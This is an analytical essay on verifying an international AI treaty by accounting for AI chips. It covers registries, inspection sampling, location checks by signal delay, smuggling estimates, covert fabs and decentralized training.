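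The balance could be wrong even if every chip is accounted for. Baker and colleagues warn that a chip designer distrusted by the other side might misstate a chip's performance. If Huawei understated the performance of all its 2026 chips by a tenth, China's declared total would be 88,000 H100-equivalents too low. Inspectors could check performance roughly by testing the chips against familiar ones, or more precisely by taking some apart layer by layer and scanning the circuits.

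China's output will probably grow. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM. In a rougher and deliberately optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million in 2030, and 1% of that would be more than 100,000. For now, supply is the limit. In *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Peddie (2026) reported in September that Huawei had admitted it could not keep up with demand.

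### Why the count needs the state's consent

The companies that make Nvidia's chips and the memory for them have separate owners and answer to several governments, so a false entry by one would probably conflict with the records of another. For chips made entirely in China, the designer, foundry, memory maker and packaging plant would all be under the same government, which could order them to falsify their records in the same way. A second count at the memory maker would add little because it would not be independent. Inspectors would have to work inside the plants, which would require China's permission.

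China would have reasons not to declare all of its chip plants. Patel and colleagues describe a growing network of shell companies around Huawei's chip business, and fabs that they believe Huawei owns and operates under other names. Declaring those fabs might give the United States a list of companies to sanction. An agreement would probably have to bar governments from using inspectors' findings to enforce export controls, and China would have to believe that other governments would comply.

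China also has little reason to trust a count at the foreign firms. Micron is American. TSMC and ASML depend on American technology and already restrict sales to China under American pressure. Chinese officials might suspect TSMC of under-reporting deliveries to the United States, so they would want their own inspectors in Taiwan and Arizona. Ilhan and colleagues recommend neutral verification bodies and data-sharing methods that protect trade secrets, partly so that rival states can accept the same checks.

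Rivals have agreed to comparable access before. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Scher and colleagues mention China's own supply chain as a caveat but still think monitoring existing production is quite feasible. Their view is plausible if China wants the agreement to work. If China refused inspections, Article VI would require its fabs to stop making AI chips, but other states could not confirm from the production records that the fabs had stopped.

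### Fabs that nobody has declared

Even full access to declared fabs would not rule out a secret one. Isaacs (2025) testified to the US Senate Finance Committee that a typical fab has 1,200 manufacturing tools, each costing millions of dollars, and that chipmaking uses more than 50 types of equipment. A state building a secret fab would also need clean rooms, a steady supply of electricity and very pure water, specialized chemicals and experienced engineers.

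But a secret fab could be much smaller than a typical one. Under the same assumptions as in the SMIC example, it would need to process about 660 wafers a month to make 100,000 H100-equivalents in a year. The fab would still need almost every type of tool, and its yields might be poor because its engineers would have few wafers to learn from. Its chips would be very expensive, but a government that wanted a hidden cluster might accept the cost.

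A secret fab would not need ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC makes its advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet machines, which can print fine features by exposing each layer several times. Patel and colleagues say that one such ASML model, the NXT:1980, is good enough, and that ASML could still sell it to China, even to some of SMIC's plants. Chinese companies have also stockpiled equipment ahead of new export controls. To find a secret fab by tracking machines, inspectors would therefore need a baseline inventory of machines as well as of chips. The machine inventory should be easier to compile, since there are far fewer machines, each is enormous, and the manufacturer usually knows where it installed them. However, the manufacturer's records would not include machines that a state builds for itself.

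The state would also have to obtain memory. The 200,000 chips in such a cluster would need 800,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) if each chip had four, like the Ascend 950DT. The state could use ordinary memory instead, which is much easier to buy, but the chips would be slower at any work that depends on moving data quickly.

Scher and Thiergart think a covert supply chain would be very difficult to build, and that international rules with whistleblower programs may be enough to expose one. They estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the expertise to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication, and they suggest checking that none of them have joined a secret project. Equipment purchases could also reveal a hidden fab. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei spent almost nothing on fab equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the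 world's fourth-largest buyer. Although Huawei used shell companies, these private analysts identified much of its fab network. But a fab with 1% of SMIC's capacity would leave much less evidence, and Huawei did not have to hide its construction sites from treaty inspectors.

Important chipmaking work can stay out of public view for months. OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* relays a Reuters report that Chinese scientists had built a prototype machine for making cutting-edge chips in a Shenzhen laboratory. Former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering the company's technology, and it filled almost an entire factory floor. Reuters revealed it that December, though intelligence agencies may have known sooner. A prototype is far from a working fab, but if China learns to make such machines, ASML's sales records will no longer show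 how many advanced fabs China could equip.

### How long the bottleneck will last

Epoch AI does not expect China's own advanced lithography machines to make a difference until after 2030. Until then, it expects SMIC to print features no finer than those of a 5-nanometre process. Huawei plans to work around this limit by stacking layers of circuits, starting with phone chips, followed by its AI chips in 2030. Much of the equipment for bonding the layers is outside US export controls. Inspectors who monitored only lithography machines would therefore miss part of the growth in China's capacity.

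AI could make all of this happen sooner. Epoch AI's forecasts are based on company roadmaps and analysts' estimates of planned capacity, so they could be too slow if AI systems took over much of the engineering. AI might help to copy foreign machines, raise yields or design chips that need less advanced equipment. The experiments would be harder to speed up, since some process changes can be judged only on finished chips. At eight months a round, five rounds would take more than three years. But engineers can test many individual steps faster, and better predictions could reduce the number of rounds.

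Scher and colleagues want to slow this progress by treaty. Article VIII of their draft, which bans research into better training algorithms, also restricts research on making AI chips and designing more powerful or efficient ones. If states obeyed it, secret fabs would stay hard to build for longer, but inspectors would have another research ban to verify.

### Looking for a fab instead of a data center

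Supporters of chip tracking can reply that a secret fab is much easier to find than a secret data center. A fab needs more kinds of specialized equipment, from fewer suppliers, and a more unusual workforce. Inspectors would also have more time to find it. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a large training run in 87 days, whereas a fab takes years to build and equip, and at SMIC's pace it might need another eight months after opening to deliver its first chips.

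The reply is convincing for a large fab that buys its machines abroad. It is weaker for a small fab in a country that already has a chip industry, where the state could take machines and engineers from declared plants and disguise the fab as part of a legitimate factory. In either case, other states would still have to search for something undeclared, and the chip registry would not help them locate it. Records of chipmaking machines could help. If a lithography machine disappeared from a declared plant, inspectors could use the records to trace its last owner and question the engineers who maintained it. If no machine was missing, they would have to rely on satellite images, suppliers' records and intelligence, and keep looking for as long as the agreement lasted.

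## Whether chips stay where the records say they are

Even if inspectors had listed every existing chip and recorded every new one at the fab, their records would become wrong if someone moved chips to an undeclared site unnoticed. There is more direct evidence about whether chips stay where they are recorded than about the other premises, because the United States has tried since 2022 to keep its best AI chips out of China, and smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands there anyway.

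### The chip registry

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) laid out the original design for a chip registry. Governments would track each wafer from the fab through packaging, and whoever last held a missing wafer or chip would be responsible for it. The company that received the finished chip would register as its owner and report any resale or damage. Shavit would exempt individual buyers as long as they held only a small fraction of all chips.

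Shavit, like Baker, would have inspectors ask owners to produce chips with randomly chosen serial numbers. Manufacturers often burn the number into the chip, where inspectors can read it physically or electronically. A match shows that the owner still has the chip and has not secretly resold it. Inspectors would also look for signs of tampering and, in Shavit's design, read a log of the chip's work. Owners who did not want inspectors in their data centers could take out the storage drives and send the chips to a neutral site.

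### How many chips inspectors have to check

Rearranging Baker's formula for random checks gives the chance that n checks find a gap when a fraction f of the recorded chips is missing:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks find a gap with 95% probability. If 0.1% are missing, it takes about 3,000. As a rule of thumb, inspectors need 3 ÷ f checks for 95% confidence. For a registry of 40 million chips, the numbers are:

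| Chips missing | Share of registry | Checks for 95% confidence | Inspectors for monthly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 1% | 300 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 1,200 | 14 |
| 40,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 0.025% | 12,000 | 144 |

The last column uses Shavit's estimate that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners brought the chips to a central place. The rounds are monthly because a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would need only 87 days for the training run in the earlier example. Even the largest number of inspectors in the table is about half the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

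Shavit's own estimate was 232 inspectors for the harder task of finding, within 30 days, a chip whose log showed it had taken part in a forbidden training run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world. Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which together come close to the computing power that exists today.

These figures are for a sample drawn from all owners together. A government could order 50 companies to each give up 1% of their chips. If inspectors then made 100 checks at only one company, they would have a 37% chance of finding nothing wrong. Shavit therefore suggests treating all owners as a single owner when governments might organize the cheating.

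Random checks also have to be quick. If 1% of the chips are at a hidden site, a sample of 300 will include about three of them. An operator with a day's notice could fetch those three, show them to the inspectors and take them back. Inspectors would have to arrive unannounced and ask to see the chips within an hour or so, or seal the building before naming the serial numbers.

Finding people to inspect chips on site would take some time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes such inspections as effective but labor-intensive, and notes that no accredited outside auditors exist yet.

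### Chips in transit, dead chips and copied identifiers

At any moment, many chips are in transit between the fab and a data center. If each of the 26 million H100-equivalents sold in the year to September 2026 spent four weeks on the way, about 2 million were in transit at once, and inspectors could not have found them at any declared site. A state could try to divert a shipment in transit and report it as late. The registry would therefore need a delivery deadline for each shipment, after which it would list the chips as missing.

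US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in selected AI chip shipments at high risk of diversion to China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can expose a smuggling route, but a device in the packaging no longer tracks the servers once someone unpacks them.

False reports of dead chips are harder to detect. Suppose 3% of the world's 40 million chips, or 1.2 million, fail each year. A state that reported 100,000 working chips as dead would raise the worldwide total by only a twelfth. Inspectors would do better to compare countries, because in a country with a tenth of the world's chips, the false reports would nearly double the expected 120,000 failures. But a state could make the increase less noticeable by spreading the reports over several years. The draft treaty would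 prevent this by counting a broken chip as working until inspectors have certified its destruction, provided they identified each chip before it was crushed.

A matching serial number also doesn't prove that the real chip is present, because an owner could put a copied number on a dummy and run the real chip elsewhere. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* warns that companies can pass an audit with replica servers that do not work. An inspector can guard against this by making the chip perform a calculation that only a real one could finish in the time allowed. Each chip could also hold a secret cryptographic key. The inspector would send the chip a random number, and the chip would return a signature that only the holder of the key could produce.

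### Checking a location by signal delay

The same key allows inspectors to check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a random number over the internet and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

greatest possible distance in km = 100 × delay in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip 3 milliseconds after contacting it over fiber, the chip is at most 300 km away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply. The chip's owner can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, and even a perfect radio link would raise the maximum distance by only half. The test can prove that a chip is near a server, but a slow reply does not prove that it is far away, because the network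 may be busy.

This method is less precise than GPS but harder to fake, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Researchers have reported median errors of less than 100 km, which is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in. IAPS estimates that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

The most thorough comparison of the options is *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It deals with export controls rather than a treaty. Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview that the team judged each method on whether its results were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The methods were physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, including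 GPS and signal delay. Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria, and every other method fell short on security.

The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of these two methods. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. But Feldgoise told Tavenner that signal delay has serious limitations, and CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine it with a small number of physical inspections. Such a system would be meant to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise thinks preventing smuggling completely is impossible.

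Location verification depends on keeping the chip's key secret, because anyone who extracted it could have another device answer for the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key, and the owner always has physical access. Shavit also assumes that a capable state could defeat a chip's electronic protections, but expects most such attacks to leave physical damage that an inspector could see. Even otherwise reliable remote checks would then need to be backed up by some inspections.

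Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by small physical quirks in its hardware instead of by a key. Their method correctly recognized up to 100% of chips in small tests, but those tests cannot show how it would perform on millions of chips. If it wrongly rejected one genuine chip in 1,000, one round of checks on 40 million chips would produce 40,000 false alarms.

A treaty would also require much more precision than export controls do. American officials mostly want to know whether a chip has left the country where it is supposed to be. Treaty inspectors would have to know whether it had left its building, since a state could move chips from a declared data center to a warehouse 20 km away. A signal travels that distance and back in only 0.2 milliseconds, which is hard to detect among ordinary network delays.

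Inspectors could put a trusted server inside each declared data center and time how long chips take to reply to it. An error of 10 microseconds corresponds to about 1 km, which is large at such short range, so the chips would have to sign their replies with very consistent timing. The host state also must not be able to move or tamper with the server. This might work for a few hundred large sites, where inspectors could install seals and cameras anyway, but it would be less practical for thousands of small ones.

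Inspectors would also have difficulty telling hidden chips from chips that were offline for ordinary reasons. If repairs, power cuts or network faults kept half a percent of 40 million chips offline on a given day, 200,000 would fail to reply, twice as many as in the hidden cluster. Inspectors would therefore have to wait several days before treating a missing reply as suspicious. Some military and high-security data centers have no outside connection, so someone would have to check their chips in person.

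### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the US Congress in May 2025 to make exported AI chips traceable. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether the chip has been diverted to a country of concern, though only "to the maximum extent practicable".

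The department could choose between several mechanisms, including inspections, company statements and location checks based on signal delay, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that the bill describes inspections as "periodic" and does not require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could prepare for it. If the department accepted company statements, the bill might add little to what inspectors could learn by asking.

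Nvidia has disagreed with industry groups, at least in private, about whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could implement the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, according to Newsroom America.

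The bill may soon become law as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In November, senators were considering it and two other chip bills for inclusion. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3, 2026, to attach three chip-export bills. Congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. If the president signs it by the end of the year and the one-year deadline survives, the tracking requirement will apply by the end of 2027.

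Even then, the act would be only a partial model for a treaty. It applies to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so China would learn nothing from it about the 72% of computing power on American soil. It also wouldn't cover chips already abroad that stay where they are, or any chips Huawei makes.

Nvidia has begun to track some chips itself. In December 2025 it announced optional software to help data center operators monitor the temperature, power use and performance of their GPUs. The software became a product called Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, operators install a small program on each server, which reports an inventory of the chips and checks their integrity. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to help prevent smuggling, Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence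 Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its board, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs and used both signal delay and data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small fraction of the chips Nvidia has sold. The tracking requirement exempts American companies, and a smuggler can choose not to install the software. But Nvidia could create a small private version of a chip registry by comparing the chips that appear in Fleet Intelligence with those it has sold to each neocloud, and asking about the rest.

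### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Estimates of smuggling are uncertain because nobody counts the chips that get through undetected. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, combines news reports with a statistical model. It mentions a smuggler who handled an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, and the arrest of three people in Singapore over servers worth $390 million. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

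Epoch AI made two separate estimates of the total through 2025. One starts with the chips that allegedly left legitimate trade, according to indictments and news reports. These number some 157,000, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up to about 530,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of such diversion.

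Epoch AI's other estimate starts with sales inside China. Reporters had found dozens of vendors, so Epoch AI multiplied a plausible number of vendors by a plausible number of chips per vendor, then added some chips for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave about 700,000. Combining the two estimates gave the 660,000 H100-equivalents mentioned earlier, which has a wide uncertainty interval. That is about 3% of the world's computing power at the time and a third of China's.

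Counted as physical chips, the estimates are closer together:

| Estimate | Period | Chips smuggled | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

Tavenner cites a figure of more than 450,000 chips, which is in line with Epoch AI's. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used the CNAS assumptions about vendors, so an error in the CNAS estimate would affect all three.

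The detection rate is the biggest source of uncertainty in Epoch AI's model. Suppose 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. The total smuggled would be 250,000 if investigators had detected 80% of it, or 2 million if they had detected 10%. Epoch AI treats both rates as possible, and it based its central guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged several people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to Epoch AI's account of the indictment, the servers went to a front company that couldn't store or use so many, and brokers moved most of them to China. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. The allegations became public ten months later, although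 the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the front company well before then.

The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose sites contained about 50,000 fewer Nvidia chips than it had imported. Huang told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers. He said the company's staff "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". He also testified that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). At the same hearing, he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*).

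Most other known cases are much smaller. Epoch AI cites reports of nearly 100 Chinese shops offering restricted chips, and of companies ordering 200 or 300 at a time. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026, through routes including university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

Trade records can also reveal smuggling, but usually late. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI published the comparison in September 2026, by which time the earliest of those servers could have been running for more than two years.

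### What smuggling proves about chip accounting

Skeptics can cite this record as evidence that chips do not stay where governments want them. The United States had strong reasons to stop the trade and could threaten smugglers with prison, yet smugglers may have supplied a third of China's computing power. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the gray market is growing faster than the institutions meant to contain it, and that people will find a way around any single point of control.

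Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that officials could not track chips in real time at scale, and that they would learn little about a chip's use from its location. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The objection about use is sound for export controls, but a treaty would partly answer it because inspectors at a declared site would also check what the chips were doing. The objection about scale is less convincing now that Nvidia has told Foster it could build the system, though this was a private assurance rather than a demonstration.

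Defenders of chip accounting reply that export controls are a poor test of it because the controls have never included a registry or routine inspections. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the US agency responsible has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export. The agency also has very limited resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Epoch AI's guess that investigators detect a quarter of smuggling therefore applies to detection through tips, trade data and occasional checks.

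The two largest cases support the defenders. Epoch AI estimates that the Supermicro case involved about 80,000 chips. If half were gone, ten random checks at the front company would have had a 99.9% chance of finding at least one missing. At Megaspeed, where 37% of the imported chips did not appear in Nvidia's count, ten checks would have had a 99% chance. These calculations assume that inspectors could demand any chip the company had received and tell a real one from a dummy. Nvidia's staff could not insist on opening every box at Megaspeed, but under a treaty, a refusal could be a violation, and Shavit would treat it as an indication of guilt.

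A single inspection is not enough, because servers can be moved afterward. According to Epoch AI, the order for 2,400 H100s in the CNAS paper was so large that Nvidia staff visited to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still lists those chips among the ones allegedly smuggled into China. Inspections would therefore have to continue for as long as the chips worked.

Small thefts are also harder to interpret than large ones. If three chips in a worldwide sample of 1,200 are missing, each from a different reseller, inspectors can estimate that roughly 0.25% of all chips, or about 100,000, are gone. With only three cases, the true number could easily be half or twice that. Inspectors also can't tell from the sample whether the missing chips are in one secret data center or scattered among hundreds of small companies that wanted to save money.

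Smugglers have also benefited because Chinese authorities, who have no reason to enforce American export controls, did not try to stop them. An agreement in which China accepted the limits itself could give those authorities a reason. China could then outlaw the trade and give inspectors its customs records while the shipments were still recent. Malaysia and Singapore could do the same. Private smuggling would then probably fall well below its present level, even without better technology.

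But the governments that join might divert chips themselves. A smuggler has to deceive the seller and get past customs, whereas a government controls customs, the police and often the companies that own the chips. Besides falsifying records, it could delay inspectors at the gate or call a building a military site. Past smuggling cases therefore don't show how well inspectors would do against a government. The nuclear record is more relevant, and the states that cheated there built secret facilities and left their declared material alone. This suggests that a government would first try to get chips that had never entered the registry.

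If a government took 100,000 recorded chips, monthly sampling would probably expose the loss within a few weeks, as long as inspectors had free access and could recognize genuine chips. Tracing the chips from their last recorded owner would be harder, because inspectors would need that same government's permission to question anyone. In the Supermicro case, investigators could question a company and its employees under American law.

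## How much computing power could stay unaccounted for, and whether it matters

Some old chips, some new chips and some chips already registered will go unaccounted for. The argument's last premise is that their combined computing power is too small for any hidden project that would matter.

### A worked chip balance

Nobody has measured the errors in a real chip registry, so the rates below are assumptions. They apply to the first year of an agreement that starts with 40 million H100-equivalents and adds 26 million, about as many as companies sold in the year ending September 2026.

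| Term | H100-equivalents | Assumed error | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 million | 2% | 800,000 |
| Production | 26 million | 0.5% | 130,000 |
| Verified present | 65 million | 0.1% | 65,000 |
| Verified destroyed | 1 million | 5% | 50,000 |

The four terms balance to zero, but each could be wrong. If the mistakes are honest and independent, and each figure in the last column is a standard error, they partly cancel and combine to:

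√(b² + p² + v² + d²) ≈ 815,000

If the last column instead shows the most that a cheating state could hide in each term, the errors add up to:

b + p + v + d = 1,045,000

That is enough for ten clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The two results are fairly close because the baseline error is much larger than the other errors. Perfect records of everything after the first day would only reduce the honest error from 815,000 to 800,000.

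Suppose inspectors worked hard on the old chips and cut the baseline error to 0.25%, or 100,000 chips. The total error would fall to about 183,000 chips if the mistakes were honest and 345,000 if they were deliberate. Cancellation would now remove almost half of the honest error but none of the deliberate error, so a cheat could fill three clusters. To keep the deliberate total below 100,000, inspectors would have to hold all four errors combined to about 0.15% of the 66 million chips they had to account for.

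These totals are for the whole world, but a single government could exploit only the errors within its reach. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing power, so a 2% error in its baseline would be 576,000 H100-equivalents. China has about 10%, so a 2% error in its baseline would be 80,000, which is less than the example cluster. A rule that allowed every country the same percentage error would give the United States about seven times as much room to hide chips as China, and Chinese negotiators would probably object.

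2% is probably too low for China because smugglers supplied so many of its chips. Tavenner compares the chips smuggled there in 2024 and 2025 to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Many of those chips are probably scattered among small buyers, but the Chinese government is better placed than any foreign inspector to find them.

The percentage of unaccounted-for chips that inspectors can tolerate also shrinks as the total stock grows. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 0.25% of a stock of 40 million but only 0.05% of a stock of 200 million. If the registry's error rate stays the same, the number of chips it misses will grow with the stock.

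### What Plan A expects to miss

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes Plan A, a detailed scenario that the project presents as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Companies in many countries would keep building larger models, slowly and with their research in public, so enforcing the deal would require policing a large and growing stock of chips.

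The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* summarizes how the tracking would work. Chip factories, the companies that buy from them and the data centers that house the chips would all have to register and admit inspectors. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centers would have to be very secure against cyberattack, and those that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. They would also have to be able to prove which code they were running. Eventually the chips would contain cryptographic software that let either government shut them down. Until that software was ready, they would have cruder off switches.

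*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, an unsigned summary, puts the tracked share of AI chips at 98.5%, which leaves 1.5% untracked. Technical notes on the plan's verification methods say the unmonitored share might be as low as 0.1%, which they describe as the optimistic end of the project's 80% interval. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so about 3 million would be untracked under the first figure and about 200,000 under the second, which is still enough for two clusters of 100,000. In the branch of the scenario where a government runs a covert project, that project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the total.

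The case for such a small gap rests mainly on the concentration of the industry. Astral Codex Ten compares the rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, and argues that chip factories would be easier to regulate than drug factories because there are fewer of them and their owners are larger. This argument supports the estimate for new chips better than the one for old chips. Today's 40 million H100-equivalents would be only a fifth of the 200 million in 2029, but if governments did not start recording until the deal, all 200 million would belong to the baseline, and the same 2% error would amount to 4 million.

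The estimate also applies only for a limited time. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, the scheme needs verification technology that would take one to two years to develop, and it assumes that untrackable computing power will become feasible in about ten years. Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's writers, lists covert projects in a follow-up post, *Plan A*, among the subjects that most need further research. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario and remain substantially uncertain. The figures are therefore best treated as considered guesses, since no one has tested a tracking system that could confirm them.

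### A significant quantity of computing power

For plutonium, the IAEA can compare a gap with 8 kg because a bomb needs a certain mass of material. Computing power has no such minimum, since a cluster half the size can do the same work in twice the time. The amount that matters depends on how much computation the forbidden project needs and how long it can run before inspectors stop it:

significant quantity = operations needed ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds before discovery)

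With the earlier assumption that a hidden H100 achieves a third of its peak speed, the formula gives these numbers of H100s:

| Operations needed | Found after 30 days | Found after 90 days | Found after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 580 | 190 | 48 |
| 10²⁵ | 5,800 | 1,900 | 480 |
| 5×10²⁶ | 290,000 | 96,000 | 24,000 |

The last row is the size of the largest known training run as of mid-2026. A state that expected to stay hidden for a year could match that run with 24,000 H100s, but if inspectors could find any cluster within a month, the state would need 290,000. Responding quickly to missing chips therefore makes a larger gap tolerable, though only for chips that were in the registry.

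The choice of threshold makes an even larger difference. Some proposals target only clusters of thousands of chips, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at 10²⁴ operations. 190 H100s could pass that limit in 90 days. That is about one in every 210,000 H100-equivalents in the present stock, so a registry would have to account for more than 99.999% of the stock to rule out a hidden cluster of that size. Plan A might leave 0.1% unmonitored, which today would be 40,000 H100-equivalents. Gathered in one place, they could do 10²⁴ operations in about ten hours.

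A registry can't meet this standard alone, which helps explain why the draft also limits how many chips can be kept together outside monitored facilities, to 16 H100-equivalents. This limit doesn't cap the total number of chips outside those facilities, but a violator who wanted 190 H100s would have to combine at least 12 collections of the largest legal size.

The draft's limit includes a safety margin, so a run slightly above it would breach the treaty but would not be a catastrophe. 190 H100s are therefore not the chip equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium. Governments could set a strict legal limit and still decide that only a much larger hidden cluster justified calling off the agreement. They would have to set both thresholds, because inspectors would never finish investigating if they treated every possible breach of the legal limit as an emergency.

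### Training on scattered chips

The table treats all the chips as if they were in one building. Splitting them among many sites makes them harder to find but slows training, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model. Developers have reduced this slowdown. In ordinary training, chips share their results after every step. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before sending the others a compressed summary of the changes.

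Developers used one of these methods, SparseLoCo, to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). They ran 20 copies of the model, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each update was 146 times smaller than the full set of changes in the usual 32-bit format. The same compression would shrink a trillion-parameter model's update from 4,000 gigabytes to about 27.

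If each step took 10 seconds, every site would compute for five minutes and then have to send those 27 gigabytes, which would take about 22 seconds on an internet line that carries 10 gigabits a second. Unless a central point merged the updates first, each site would also have to receive them from 19 other sites. That would take about seven minutes and could more than double the length of the run. A line ten times as fast would cut the seven minutes to about 42 seconds. A state that could hide 20 sites could probably also supply them with good fiber connections, so bandwidth alone would not stop it.

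This calculation assumes that the method works as well on a much larger model, which nobody has shown. Covenant-72B reportedly performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 model, but its developers did not train the same model conventionally for comparison. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful decentralized run at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and notes that even this run used specialized AI chips. The largest known training run used about 5×10²⁶ operations, so 0.1% of that is about 5×10²³. Decentralized training is far from the scale of the leading models, but it is already within a factor of two of the draft treaty's limit.

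A violator might also use declared data centers for part of a hidden cluster's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and developers adjust it according to how well it did. The attempts can take much of the computing power, yet they look like ordinary use of a model. A violator could run them openly in a declared data center and use the hidden chips only to adjust the model. The violator would have to keep loading the updated model into the declared site, so inspectors could obstruct this by limiting how much data goes in. Without such a limit, a hidden cluster could contribute to a much larger training run than its size suggests.

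### Phones, laptops and gaming computers

Registries of AI chips leave out consumer devices, which together have a great deal of computing power. These devices are hard to combine because each has little memory and most have slow connections. Plan A estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

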